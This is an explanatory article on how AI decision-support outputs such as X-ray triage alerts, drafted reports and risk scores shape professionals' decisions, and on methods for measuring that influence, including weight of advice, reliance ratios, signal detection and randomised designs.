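# How AI decision-support outputs shape professional judgement, and how to audit that influence

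## What decision-support systems produce and what it means to rely on them

A decision-support system is software that gives a person a score, recommendation, ranking, summary or draft to use in a decision that the person formally makes. For example, a radiologist reads an X-ray on which software has already outlined a suspicious patch. A judge sets bail with a risk score in the file, a recruiter opens a ranked list of applicants, and a benefits officer signs a letter that a language model drafted. The output is whatever the system shows about the case, and the decision-maker is the person who makes or signs the decision.

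The influence of an output is the difference between the decision a person makes with it and the decision the same person would have made without it. Influence is hard to study mostly because only one of these decisions ever happens. A hospital cannot, for example, have the same radiologist read the same X-ray fresh both with the system's marks and without them.

### From image to signed report

*AI-based chest X-ray prioritization in the lung cancer diagnostic pathway* (Woznitza, Smith and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial that followed 93,326 chest X-rays requested by family doctors in England, at five hospital trusts of the National Health Service (NHS), between July 2023 and December 2024. Each image went, under a pseudonym, to a cloud service running qXR, a commercial tool that looks for 29 kinds of abnormality, and came back to the hospital's image archive with marks and labels. *Implementing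 AI innovation in radiology departments in the English NHS* (Stavropoulou, Scarbrough and colleagues, 2026), which draws on interviews with staff at the trial's sites, reports that the person reading the X-ray saw an extra copy of the image on screen, showing the region of interest and a name for each finding.

On randomly chosen days, the software also sent an alert to the worklist, the queue of images waiting for a report, so that staff could report the suspected abnormal ones at once. On the other days, the marks still appeared, but the queue kept its usual order. On all days, a radiologist or a radiographer trained in reporting looked at the image, then wrote and signed the report that other clinicians acted on.

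The person who signs off on a decision usually has information that the software lacks. One consultant radiologist told Stavropoulou and colleagues that a human reader also weighs the patient's age, ethnicity and clinical history, "whereas your tool is just saying there's a blob there". Similarly, in a benefits claim, software may turn forms and medical letters into an eligibility score or a case summary, and an officer then signs the award or refusal.

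### Where an output can act

The trial's alerts changed the order of work. The median time from X-ray to report fell from 47 hours to 34, but later steps showed little or no difference. The median wait for a CT scan, the more detailed scan that follows a suspicious X-ray, was 53 days with and without the alerts, and the median time to a lung cancer diagnosis was 44 days with them and 46 without. Woznitza and colleagues think this was probably because hospitals lacked the capacity to report immediately and arrange the next tests. Order can matter far more in emergencies. *Artificial Intelligence Across the Radiology Workflow* (2026), a review, cites one deployment in which the median time to detect bleeding inside the skull fell from 512 minutes to 19. However, moving one case up a queue moves others down, and where an office only has time for the top of the list, the ranking also determines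 which cases get reviewed at all.

Defaults work differently because they take effect if the decision-maker does nothing. A draft contains many of them. Huang, Wittbrodt and colleagues (2025), in *Efficiency and Quality of Generative AI–Assisted Radiograph Reporting*, put a model into live use at Northwestern Medicine, a 12-hospital system based in Chicago. The model writes a whole X-ray report within seconds. The draft appears in a template inside the ordinary reporting software, and the radiologist checks, edits and signs it. A sentence stating that the lungs are clear stays in the report unless the radiologist removes it, so agreeing with it requires no typing.

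The draft also supplies wording. For the median chest X-ray, the words that radiologists replaced, added or deleted came to 31% of the draft's length, compared with 63% for X-rays of other body parts. Much of the model's wording for chest X-rays therefore went out unchanged under the radiologist's name. Huang and colleagues found that reports took 15.5% less time with the drafts, and that radiologists who rated 800 reports, without knowing which had started as drafts, found no difference in clinical accuracy. That is reassuring about average quality, but it does not measure influence, because two equally accurate reports can differ in how firmly they state a doubtful finding. This difference might matter for findings such as pneumothorax, air trapped between the lung and the chest wall. When the study tested the model as an alarm for pneumothorax, the model missed nine cases that warranted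 a call to the clinical team. In eight of them, the radiologist had written of a "small", "suspected" or "uncertain" pneumothorax, while the model's draft stated that there was no significant one.

Information missing from an output is harder to notice than information it contains. Janhonen, Saadeh and colleagues (2025), in a paper on complacency in medicine, give the example of an algorithm that recommends sending a hospital patient home to have physical therapy there. The recommendation may be sound based on the medical record alone. But the algorithm had no data showing that the patient cannot walk even on level ground and lives in a building with stairs at the entrance and more stairs up to the bedroom. A radiologist can at least see the whole image next to the system's marks, whereas an officer who reads a half-page summary of a 200-page claim can spot a missing doctor's letter only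 by opening the file.

Recommendations are the most visible way a decision-support system influences professionals, who reject many of them. In the NHS trial, the tool's findings and the signed report differed on 30% of X-rays. On those X-rays the tool had marked 7,089 nodules (small round shadows that can be early tumours), and the reference reading by radiology staff confirmed 1,306 of them. Reporters told the researchers that they could dismiss most false marks quickly. The 30% does not measure how independent their judgement was, since they could see the tool's marks in both arms of the trial. Woznitza and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot tell what a reporter would have found alone.

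One product can act at several of these points at once. *Impact of AI-Triaged Worklists and AI-Assisted Report Generation on Radiology Turnaround Times* (2026) describes a hospital where software both ordered the queue and helped write reports for eight radiologists. The study assessed reporting efficiency but not diagnostic accuracy. Comparing only final recommendations with final decisions in such a hospital would miss any effect of the queue order or the software's wording.

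### Support and automated decisions

In decision support, a person decides what to do with a system's output, whereas in automated decision-making the output takes effect without a person making the decision. Regulation sometimes requires a person to be involved. For example, Stavropoulou and colleagues note that UK regulation does not allow AI to be the sole reader of an X-ray.

A signature does not prove that the person decided anything. Janhonen and colleagues use the term "decision substitution" for cases where a vendor sells a tool as support but busy clinicians use it in place of their own assessment. By their test, a tool substitutes for the decision if nobody could, in a reasonable clinical time, assess the factors behind its recommendation well enough to adopt it as valid. Taken literally, this test is too strict. Few radiologists could trace how a neural network arrived at a mark,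 yet any of them can look at the marked spot and judge whether a nodule is there. It seems to matter more whether the decision-maker has independent evidence to check the output against, and the time to do it. The radiologist has the image, but someone reviewing the discharge recommendation may lack such evidence because the staircase is missing from the record.

Even when a person still makes the decision, automation "does not merely supplant but changes human activity" (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000). *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* separates four functions that a machine can take over to varying degrees: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. A system that automates only the first two can formally leave the choice to a person and still determine most of what that person knows.

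### Trust and reliance

Trusting a system is different from relying on it, which is an action. Lee and See, in *Trust in automation* (2004), define trust as the attitude that an agent, which may be a machine, will help someone reach a goal when the outcome is uncertain and the person is vulnerable. In their account, beliefs about the system shape trust, trust shapes the intention to use the system, and that intention leads to reliance. But an operator who trusts an automatic controller may still not rely on it, either because there is no time to engage it or because engaging it seems more trouble than it is worth.

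People also sometimes have to rely on a system they do not much trust, as Raees and Papangelis (2026) point out in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*. A caseworker with sixty files and one summarising tool is probably in that position. A survey of staff trust is therefore a poor substitute for evidence about their decisions.

Researchers define "appropriate reliance" as the ability to tell correct advice from incorrect advice and act accordingly. Raees and Papangelis found 22 studies that measured it by people's behaviour rather than their reported feelings. Twenty of those studies used novices, and only two used people with expertise in the field or experience of AI. The definitions are about as clear as they have ever been, but they come from research conducted mostly on people who do not make such decisions professionally.

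### Relying too much, too little, or without looking

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Over-reliance | Following an output when the person should have rejected it | The tool marks a harmless shadow as a nodule, and the radiologist recommends a CT scan |
| Under-reliance | Rejecting an output when the person should have followed it | The tool marks a real tumour, and the radiologist dismisses it as a blood vessel |
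| Automation bias | The tendency to accept an automated output in place of checking the case oneself | Late in a shift, a radiologist reads the labels and barely looks at the image |
| Commission error | A mistake made by following a wrong output | The signed report describes fluid around the lung that exists only in the draft |
| Omission error | A mistake made by missing something because the system did not flag it | The tool leaves a pneumothorax unmarked, and the radiologist passes over it |
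| Anchoring | The pull of a value or suggestion already seen on a later judgement | An officer who would have awarded 30 hours of care a week sees a suggested 10 and settles on 20 |

Over-reliance and automation bias often occur together, but they differ. A radiologist who studies an image closely, weighs the tool's mark and is wrongly persuaded by it has over-relied on the tool without failing to check. A radiologist who signs off labels after a glance shows automation bias, but no error reveals it until the tool is wrong. Anchoring can occur even when someone rejects the output. The officer in the table turned the suggestion down but still moved ten hours towards it.

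The words "should have" in the first two definitions presuppose that there was a correct answer and that the decision-maker could have reached it at the time. A bad outcome after a rejected output is a reason to review the case, but it does not establish that the rejection was wrong. In the NHS trial, 53 of the 558 lung cancers were in patients whose X-ray the tool had classed as abnormal and the human report as normal. Their median time to diagnosis was 106 days, compared with 38 days where both had found something abnormal. The longer delay could suggest under-reliance, but Woznitza and colleagues know of only a few cases in which later review showed a definite error by the reporter, and the tool's finding may have been unrelated to the cancer.

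### How the idea of automation bias developed

The vocabulary of reliance comes from research on automation in settings such as cockpits and control rooms. In the 1990s, human-factors researchers wrote of the "misuse" and "disuse" of automation, which roughly mean what we now call over-reliance and under-reliance. Lee and See illustrate misuse with the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, whose crew failed to intervene when the automated navigation malfunctioned. The ship drifted off course for 24 hours and ran aground. For disuse, they cite paper-mill operators who rejected automatic controllers and lost the benefit of them.

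Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka, two psychologists who worked with NASA's Ames Research Center, made automation bias a research subject in its own right. In a 1998 study of airline pilots, they and their colleagues used the term for the omission and commission errors people make when they use automated cues as a shortcut instead of searching vigilantly for information. That definition covers both the errors and their cause, but later writers mostly use the term only for the tendency to take the shortcut, so two studies of "automation bias" may measure different things.

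In *Automation*, a report to NASA from the late 1990s, Skitka tested whether omission errors were more than the ordinary inattention people show without computers. Eighty students flew simulated missions, keeping a symbol on a moving target while they watched gauges and a map. Half had an automated aid that announced events and recommended responses, but it gave no prompt for six of the hundred events. Students with the aid missed 2.44 of those six on average, and students without it missed 0.18. Over all hundred events, however, the aided group did better, with 88.7 correct responses against 83.7. Anyone looking only at the totals would not have seen the new kind of error that came with the aid.

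The students followed most of the aid's wrong instructions even though they were sceptical of it. They knew that the gauges were always right and the aid was not, and they estimated its reliability at about 81% when it was really 94%. Skitka then ran three further studies, with scenarios about an aircraft, a car and a nuclear plant, in which the computer's advice and the gauge readings were equally easy to see. Participants no longer preferred the computer's advice. Skitka concluded that people had failed to look at the gauges, rather than looking at them and discounting the readings. Choosing between two readings in a scenario is very different from flying, but if the conclusion holds, the layout of a screen may affect how much people rely on an aid as much as their opinion of it does.

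Until 2010, researchers mostly treated automation bias separately from complacency, the failure to keep monitoring a system that seems to be running well. That year, Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey argued in their review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, that the two overlap and depend on similar processes of attention. Complacency appears when several tasks compete for a person's attention, it affects experts as well as beginners, and simple practice does not remove it. The review also concluded that neither training nor instructions prevent automation bias. However, Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt (2011), in *Automation bias*, listed training and an emphasis on the user's accountability among the things that reduce it.

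By then the idea had reached medicine. Goddard and colleagues drew on 74 studies from healthcare and other fields and found the same pattern as in Skitka's simulator. Decision support improved performance in most research, but it also introduced new errors that often went unrecognised. The concern has since spread to government. *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, focuses mainly on national security and the military, and cites harms ranging from false legal accusations to death.

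The aids in these early experiments produced an alarm or a short instruction. A language model can also produce the reasons, in prose that can be hard to tell from a colleague's. *Effectiveness, Safety, and Workflow Burden of Large Language Model–Based Medical Report Generation* (2026), a systematic review, describes a large chest X-ray study in which readers found 70.5% of AI-written preliminary reports acceptable, compared with 73.3% of radiologists' own. With acceptance rates that close, style gives a busy reader little help in spotting the bad reports. *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), a review of AI and clinical reasoning, suggests that fluent, assured language may make automation bias more likely because it conveys more confidence than the content warrants. None of the studies it identified had tested this directly.

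## How influence on a decision is measured

The agreement rate, the share of final decisions that match the system's output, is the easiest figure for an organisation to compute. A high agreement rate does not show that the output influenced anyone. If a caseworker working alone would give the same answer as a risk tool on 70 of 100 claims, the agreement rate will be 70% even if the caseworker never opens the tool.

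To estimate what a person would have decided alone, most researchers ask the person to record an initial judgement, then show them the output and ask for a final decision. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, took this two-step procedure from research on human advisers. Of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 use it. *Barriers to AI Adoption* (2025), an experiment with workers who classified images, used it because when a worker sees a recommendation first and makes the same choice, researchers cannot tell whether the worker followed the recommendation or reached the same answer independently.

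Asking people to decide both before and after they see the AI's output has drawbacks. Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025) point out in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality* that in many real jobs nobody makes a separate first decision, and that people may anchor on their first guess. Some people would also change their answer on a second look without seeing any output, so a careful study needs a control group that answers twice without it.

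Another option is to compare people who see the output with similar people who do not. *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (2026) compared the treatments that clinicians chose with and without AI advice. If unaided clinicians already choose the advised treatment half the time, only agreement above half is evidence of influence. This method avoids asking clinicians for a decision before they see the output, but it measures influence on a group and cannot identify which clinicians' decisions the advice changed.

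### Numerical judgements

When the judgement is a number, the usual measure is the weight of advice, the share of the distance from the initial judgement to the advice that the final judgement moves:

weight of advice = (final − initial) / (advice − initial)

Suppose a probation officer puts the chance that someone will reoffend at 40%. The system's score is 70%, and the officer revises the estimate to 55%. The weight is (55 − 40) / (70 − 40) = 0.5. A weight of 0 means the officer kept the original estimate, and a weight of 1 means the officer adopted the system's score. Because the weight is a ratio, researchers can compare it across judgements in different units, such as percentages and hours of care.

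The formula fails when the advice equals the initial judgement. If the officer had started at 70%, the denominator would be zero and the weight would be undefined, even if the score made the officer much more confident. A small gap between the advice and the initial judgement can also produce a large weight. An officer who starts at 68%, sees 70% and ends at 73% has a weight of 2.5, and a few cases like that can dominate an average.

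Values outside the range from 0 to 1 may also reflect real behaviour. An officer who moves from 40% to 34% after seeing a score of 70% has moved away from the advice and has a weight of −0.2. One who moves from 40% to 85% has a weight of 1.5, and may have taken the score as confirming a suspicion. Campagner, Fregosi and colleagues (2026), in *Under what influence*, tabulate the measure with absolute values, which hides whether the officer moved towards the advice or away from it. An officer who moves from 40% to 10% then gets a weight of 1, the same as one who adopts the score.

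Researchers therefore have to choose which cases to drop and how to treat extreme values. *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026) reports how much these choices matter in a study of 69 participants who received advice from a company's AI, a personal AI and a human expert. One of its summaries keeps only rounds in which the advice was at least five units from the initial judgement, and limits every weight to between 0 and 1. In that summary, the average weights for the three sources differed by at most 0.056, and none of the differences was statistically significant. A drawback of limiting the weights is that every move away from the advice is recorded as zero.

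The study's alternative is to estimate a single weight from all rounds together, choosing the value that best predicts the final judgements. Rounds with small gaps then have little effect on the estimate, because each round counts in proportion to the square of its gap. A round with a gap of 30 units counts nine times as much as one with a gap of 10. The estimate therefore mostly reflects how people respond when their judgement is far from the system's output, which may differ from how they respond when the two are close.

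The weight given to an AI's advice also depends on the person as much as on the system. In *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026), participants estimated the probability that the person in each of 160 photographs was over 21. The study estimated each participant's weight on the AI separately. Participants who were 50 points more confident in their own first estimates, on a 100-point scale, gave the AI about 0.14 less weight. Those who believed the AI was 50 percentage points more accurate gave it about 0.17 more. An office that finds a higher weight after a software update should check whether its staff have changed before attributing the increase to the update.

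The weight does not show whether the officer's estimate became more accurate. Moving from 40% to 55% reduces the error if the best estimate was 60% and increases it if the best estimate was 40%.

### Yes-or-no judgements

For a yes-or-no decision, the weight of advice is either 1, if the person switches to the system's answer, or 0, if they don't. Its average is the switch fraction, which is the number of switches divided by the number of cases in which the person and the system initially disagreed. When the correct answers are known, researchers can also separate switches to the right answer from switches to the wrong one.

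The table shows one person's decisions in 100 cases. The person switches to the system's answer in 15 of the 20 cases where only the system was right, and in 4 of the 10 where only the person's initial judgement was right. In the other 70 cases, the system's answer matches the person's initial judgement, and the person keeps it.

| Before the person sees the output | Cases | Final decision matches the output | Final decision is correct |
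|---|---|---|---|
| Both right | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| Only the person right | 10 | 4 | 6 |
| Only the system right | 20 | 15 | 15 |
| Both wrong | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| Total | 100 | 89 | 81 |

The agreement rate is 89%, but the person would have agreed with the system in 70 of the 100 cases without seeing its output. The output changed the person's decision in 19 of the other 30 cases, a switch fraction of 63%. Accuracy rose from 70% for the person alone to 81%, because 15 switches were helpful and 4 were harmful. The system alone would have scored 80%, so the person's review added one correct decision.

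Schemmer and colleagues propose two ratios for judging such behaviour. Relative AI reliance is the share of cases in which the person switched to the system's answer when they were initially wrong and the system was right, here 15/20 = 0.75. Relative self-reliance is the share in which the person kept their own answer when they were initially right and the system was wrong, here 6/10 = 0.6. Both ratios equal 1 for someone who always picks the better answer.

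They leave out the 70 confirming cases because when a person gives the same answer throughout, it is unclear which source they relied on. They also see an ethical difference between a decision-maker who gave up a correct answer because of the system and one who would have been wrong anyway.

The rate of harmful switches is 4/10 = 0.4, or 1 minus relative self-reliance. A report should state the denominator, because the same four switches are 4% of all cases and 21% of all switches. With only ten cases in which the person was right and the system wrong, a relative self-reliance of 0.6 is compatible with a true rate from about 0.3 to 0.8.

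Neither ratio means much alone. Someone who follows the system in 90% of disagreements without looking at the case will tend to score 0.9 on relative AI reliance and 0.1 on relative self-reliance. The two scores add up to 1 at any rate of blind switching, so a sum above 1 is a sign of some ability to tell good advice from bad. In the example the sum is 1.35. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) found that explanations using examples raised relative AI reliance compared with explanations that highlighted features, but lowered relative self-reliance compared with no explanation. Someone who read only the first result might think the examples helped people judge the advice.

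Combined scores can mislead in the same way. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), adding explanations raised overall appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points with one form of advice and 3.8 with another. But participants overrode wrong advice 37.7% of the time with explanations and 40.0% without them, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

*Beyond AI advice* (2026) treats taking advice as a problem of signal detection, the theory of how people tell signals from noise. Switching to correct advice is a hit, and switching to wrong advice is a false alarm. In the example, the hit rate is 0.75 and the false-alarm rate is 0.4. The person and the system are both right in 60% of cases, and the final decision is right in all of these. Only the person is right in 10% of cases, and they keep their answer in 0.6 (1 − 0.4) of those, which adds 6 percentage points. Only the system is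 right in 20% of cases, and the person switches in 0.75 of those, which adds 15 points. The final decisions are therefore right in 81% of cases.

Such a model can separate a person's ability to discriminate from their general readiness to switch. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) gives the standard formulas, in which H is the hit rate, F the false-alarm rate and Z converts a rate into a position on the normal curve:

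sensitivity = Z(H) − Z(F)

criterion = −0.5 × [Z(H) + Z(F)]

The person in the table has a sensitivity of about 0.93, where 0 would mean no ability to discriminate. Their criterion is about −0.21, and a negative value means they lean towards switching. *Beyond AI advice* reports that this leaning improves accuracy when the system is more accurate than the person and can reduce it when the person is more accurate.

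Accuracy alone cannot distinguish these situations. Schoeffer and colleagues describe a system that is right 70% of the time and two hypothetical explanations that both raise users' accuracy from 50% to 60%. With the first explanation, people follow only 30% of outputs, rejecting every wrong one but also many correct ones. With the second, they follow 90% of outputs, including every wrong one. This difference matters to an organisation that relies on people to catch the system's mistakes.

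Their equations recover this breakdown from the system's accuracy, the agreement rate and the final accuracy. In the 100-case example, these are 80%, 89% and 81%, which imply that the person followed 75 correct outputs and 14 wrong ones, and rejected 5 correct outputs and 6 wrong ones. But these numbers do not measure influence, because someone who ignored the system and reached the same 100 decisions alone would produce the same figures.

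### Following too often, or in the wrong cases

Appropriate reliance is usually defined as following the system when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, object that this definition mixes up estimating how likely the system is to be right with choosing sensibly given that estimate. Suppose a system is right nine times out of ten, a caseworker alone is right six times out of ten, and nothing in the file helps to identify the system's mistakes. The caseworker's best policy is to follow every output, but under the usual definition this counts as over-reliance every time the system errs.

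The usual definition can also suggest over-reliance when a person follows the system slightly less often than is ideal. In the example, the person followed the system in 19 of the 30 disagreements, while the ideal number was 20. But of the 19 wrong final decisions, 14 match a wrong output and only 5 reject a correct one, so a manager might mistakenly tell staff to follow the system less.

Guo and colleagues instead define the reliance level as the probability that the person chooses the system's answer when the two disagree. They compare the person with an ideal decision-maker who has the same information and must choose between the same two answers. Their method has four steps, applied here to the 100 cases with one point for each correct decision.

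1. The baseline is the better of two fixed policies, always following the system or always following the person. Here it is 80.
2. The benchmark is the best score available from choosing case by case. An ideal chooser gets the 60 cases where both are right and all 30 disagreements, which makes 90. Nobody can rescue the ten cases where both are wrong by choosing between the two answers.
3. The constrained benchmark is the best score for an ideal chooser who must follow the system exactly as often as the real person did, in 19 disagreements. This chooser follows 19 of the 20 correct outputs and rejects all ten wrong ones, which makes 89.
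4. The person's actual score is 81.

Combining the person and the system could add at most 10 points, the gap between baseline and benchmark. The person lost one of those points by following the system slightly too rarely, a reliance loss of 1/10 = 0.1, and eight by switching in the wrong cases, a discrimination loss of 8/10 = 0.8. Telling this person to trust the system more, or to trust it less, would therefore barely improve their decisions.

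Guo and colleagues found a similar pattern when they reanalysed a 2021 experiment by Bansal and colleagues, in which people answered law-school admission questions with an AI about as accurate as they were. Explanations had not improved performance, and Bansal's team suspected over-reliance. The reanalysis confirmed that participants followed the AI more often than was ideal, but this reduced their performance very little. Nearly all the loss came from misjudging which of the AI's answers to accept. In another reanalysed experiment, on spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI was so much better than the participants that the benchmark barely exceeded the baseline, which left little room for any explanation to produce a gain from teamwork.

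The method depends heavily on the benchmark. To score 90, the ideal chooser would have to be able to tell from the available information which side was right in all 30 disagreements, so Guo and colleagues treat this kind of figure as an upper bound. They find a lower bound by grouping similar cases and identifying the best choice for each group. If nothing in the file distinguishes good outputs from bad ones, the best achievable score is the baseline, and it would be unfair to blame anyone for failing to tell them apart.

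The framework also requires a choice between two answers, so it does not cover the probation officer who settles on 55%. However, unlike the ratios of Schemmer and colleagues, it can weight some errors more heavily than others. A hospital could count a missed tumour as far worse than an unnecessary scan.

### Influence without a known right answer

Many professional decisions never acquire a ground truth. Nobody finds out whether the rejected applicant would have done the job better, or whether 20 hours of care a week was the correct award. Influence is still measurable in these cases if chance determines what the output recommends:

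influence = P(choose A when the output favours A) − P(choose A when the output favours B)

Suppose recruiters choose between two job applicants, A and B, in each of 200 pairs. The system recommends A in 100 randomly chosen pairs and B in the rest. Recruiters choose A in 68 of the pairs where the system recommends A and in 45 of the pairs where it recommends B, so the influence is 0.68 − 0.45 = 0.23. Because the recommendations were assigned at random, they are the only systematic difference between the two sets of pairs, and the influence can be measured without knowing which applicant was better. With only 200 pairs, the 95% confidence interval is wide, from about 0.10 to 0.36.

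Some recruiters would choose A in a given pair whatever the output, and some would choose B. These choices cancel out in the subtraction, so the result is the share of choices that would follow the recommendation whether it favoured A or B, minus the share that would go against it in both cases. A result of zero could therefore mean that the recommendation changes nobody's choice, or that following it and going against it are equally common.

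The formula compares one recommendation with its opposite, not with the absence of any output. Adding a group that sees no recommendation allows the second comparison. If recruiters in that group chose A in half the pairs, an output favouring A moved recruiters by 18 points and an output favouring B by only 5. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2024) gives a framework for experiments that randomise whether the decision-maker gets a recommendation. Its design requires the recommendation to affect the outcome only through the human decision. If a recommendation also triggered an automatic letter to the applicant, for instance, the comparison would no longer isolate its effect on the recruiter.

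Randomising a system's outputs can also change how people respond to them. *Designing Algorithmic Recommendations to Achieve Human-AI Complementarity* (2024) analyses experiments that assign each case at random to one of several recommendation rules. The analysis has to assume that people respond to a given recommendation in the same way whichever rule produced it. If recruiters notice that the randomised system often prefers the weaker applicant, they will probably start ignoring its recommendations, and the experiment will then underestimate the real system's influence.

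Some recent experiments use decisions with several defensible answers. *Do People Follow AI Advice?* (2026) had participants in Korea divide a pension among eleven products, then showed them a portfolio from one of two GPT models and let them revise their own. If participants are assigned to the models at random, any systematic difference between the groups' final portfolios is due to which model's portfolio they saw. *Annie, Are You Okay?* (2026) measured how 240 people's investment rankings changed after a conversation with an AI. It randomised how the AI personalised its style and arguments but kept the recommendation constant. It can compare the effects of different kinds of personalisation more reliably than it can measure the total effect of the advice, because participants might have changed some of their rankings without the advice.

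### Fuller sets of measures

Campagner and colleagues argue that researchers should report a set of measures. The initial judgement, the system's output and the final decision can each be right or wrong, and the paper derives 14 figures from the eight possible combinations. Its influence index is the change in agreement with the system from the initial judgement to the final decision, corrected for agreement expected by chance.

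Two of the four medical experiments analysed with these measures show that agreement with an AI reveals little about its influence. Radiologists reading knee scans agreed with a simulated AI in 71% of final decisions, and orthopaedists reading spinal X-rays agreed with a real one in 72%. Yet the influence index was 0.00 for the radiologists and 0.27 for the orthopaedists. The radiologists changed their answers in only 6% of cases and tended to reject the AI's advice even when it was right. The X-ray experiment was small, with only seven orthopaedists and 12 images.

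The correction for chance makes the index hard to compare between workplaces. In the 100-case example, agreement rose by 19 points. If yes and no are equally common answers, the index is 0.38. If only a fifth of the answers are yes, the same rise gives an index of about 0.59, because two parties who mostly answer no will often agree by chance.

Campagner and colleagues also try to account for cases where the AI confirms the person's answer. They count a confirmed correct answer as appropriate reliance if the person's confidence rises, and a confirmed wrong answer if it falls. This captures an effect that the ratios leave out, but in the X-ray experiment the score for "appropriate influence" was negative even though the odds of an error were twice as high without the AI as with it. This may be because an orthopaedist who is right and already fully confident cannot become more confident, so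 the case does not count as appropriate.

They also propose replacing the ratios of Schemmer and colleagues with odds ratios calculated over all cases, which they expect to be more precise. In the 100-case example, however, an odds ratio for automation bias would still be based on four harmful switches and six correct refusals, and the larger denominator would add no evidence about how people treat wrong advice.

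Researchers have not settled on a common set of measures. Raees and Papangelis found that 16 of their 22 studies reported accuracy, 13 reported over-reliance and ten reported relative AI reliance. Studies can also use the same name for different counts. Ten studies used a traditional definition of over-reliance, which includes any final decision that matches a wrong output, whatever the person thought at first. By that definition, the person in the example over-relied on 14 of the 20 wrong outputs (70%), compared with 4 out of 10 (40%) by the definition of Schemmer and colleagues. Readers can calculate either figure if a study publishes all eight counts.

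Most of these measures also assume that an output is either right or wrong and that a person either accepts or rejects it. Raees and Papangelis note that text from generative AI often fits neither assumption, and that research has barely explored what to measure instead. For example, the share of a draft that radiologists rewrite measures their agreement with it rather than its influence on them, since they might have written many of the same sentences themselves. A hospital could learn more by randomly varying one feature of the drafts, such as whether a doubtful finding is called "possible" or "probable", and comparing how often "probable" appears in the signed reports for each version.

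## Why outputs are taken as neutral or authoritative

Words such as "probable" and "high risk" read as descriptions of a case. They also reflect choices people made beforehand about what the system predicts, which records it uses, and how likely something has to be before the label appears. The screen usually shows only the resulting label.

### Choices inside a score

Huang, Schmacker and Ullrich (2026), in *AI Adoption by Human Experts*, asked family doctors in Denmark to imagine a tool for patients with symptoms of a urinary tract infection. It gives a positive or negative result for bacterial infection, which antibiotics can treat. The tool predicts the result of a laboratory urine culture, which takes two to four days. The culture result is a reasonable target, but predicting it is different from deciding whether the patient should get antibiotics. A patient with type 1 diabetes may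 be no more likely to have an infection than someone else with the same symptoms, yet has more to gain from treatment because complications are more likely.

The tool draws on the patient's past consultations, diagnoses, prescriptions, laboratory results and hospital stays, so it has little data on someone who rarely sees a doctor. A tool of this kind also learns from patients whose doctors sent a urine sample to a laboratory, and these patients may differ from those whose doctors did not.

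Users need to know what goes into a score to avoid counting the same evidence twice. In one part of the experiment, doctors saw the tool's result alongside the result of a dipstick, a quick urine test. The researchers told some doctors that the tool had already used the dipstick result and told others that it had not. The dipstick gave the first group no new information, but both groups changed their estimates by almost the same amount.

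The third choice is the cut-off, the probability above which the system flags a case. Suppose that missing a case costs nine times as much as a false alarm. If the probability that someone is a case is p, the expected cost of not flagging them is 9p and the expected cost of flagging them is 1 − p. Flagging is cheaper whenever 9p is greater than 1 − p, which means whenever p is above 1/(1 + 9), or 10%. In general:

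cut-off = 1 / (1 + cost of a missed case / cost of a false alarm)

If a missed case is treated as nine times as bad as a false alarm, the cut-off for flagging someone is 10%, so a person with a 12% risk may appear on the screen as "high risk". Of 100 such people, 88 are not cases, but flagging all of them still does less harm than flagging none (88 units, compared with 12 × 9 = 108). If a missed case were only four times as bad, the cut-off would be 20%, and the same person would not get the label. The label "high risk" therefore combines an estimate of the person's risk with a judgement about how much worse a missed case is than a false alarm.

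Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg (2019), in *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis*, apply this reasoning to prostate biopsies. A doctor who would do at most ten biopsies to find one high-grade cancer has a risk cut-off of 10%. The guide calls the cut-off a "preference" because it depends on how the doctor and patient value the possible outcomes. A patient with young children may want a biopsy at a lower risk than an older patient who dislikes invasive procedures. A system that applies one cut-off to everybody therefore has one preference built in, which may not match the patient's.

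The right cut-off can also change even if the patient doesn't. Vickers and colleagues imagine a drug that lowers the risk of a heart attack by a tenth but causes an equally serious side effect in 1% of patients. The drug is worth taking only if the patient's risk is above 10%. If a better drug lowers the risk by a fifth, the cut-off falls to 5%, and many people who were "low risk" become "high risk".

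*Development and external multicenter validation of a multimodal nomogram* tests a model that estimates the risk of significant prostate cancer from MRI findings and a blood marker. Raising the cut-off for biopsy from 20% to 30% would have spared another 34 men a biopsy, but six of them had a significant cancer. *Extensions to decision curve analysis, a novel method for evaluating diagnostic tests* derives a ratio from the 20% cut-off, at which one missed cancer is as bad as four unnecessary biopsies. At that ratio, the change is slightly worthwhile, because it avoids 28 unnecessary biopsies and the six missed cancers are as bad as 24. If a missed cancer is as bad as nine unnecessary biopsies, the six are as bad as 54, and the change does more harm than good. More data on these men would not settle which ratio is right.

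Even users who know a system's accuracy may not account for its cut-off. The Danish tool had a low cut-off, which gave it a sensitivity of 80% (it flags 80% of infected patients) and a specificity of 60% (it clears 60% of uninfected ones). A positive result therefore doubles the odds of infection, while a negative result cuts them to a third. If a patient's initial probability of infection is 50%, a positive result should raise it to about 67% and a negative result should lower it to 25%. Doctors allowed for this asymmetry when given a dipstick result with the same stated accuracy. With the AI, they treated positive and negative results as equally informative, and they prescribed antibiotics more often after a negative AI result than after a negative dipstick.

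### Do people defer to machines?

These hidden choices matter more if people accept an output because it comes from a machine. Two well-known papers from before the spread of language models seem to conflict on whether people do.

*Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) reports that people lose confidence in an algorithm faster than in a human forecaster after seeing both make the same mistake. People were especially reluctant to use an algorithm after seeing it perform, even if they saw it outperform the human.

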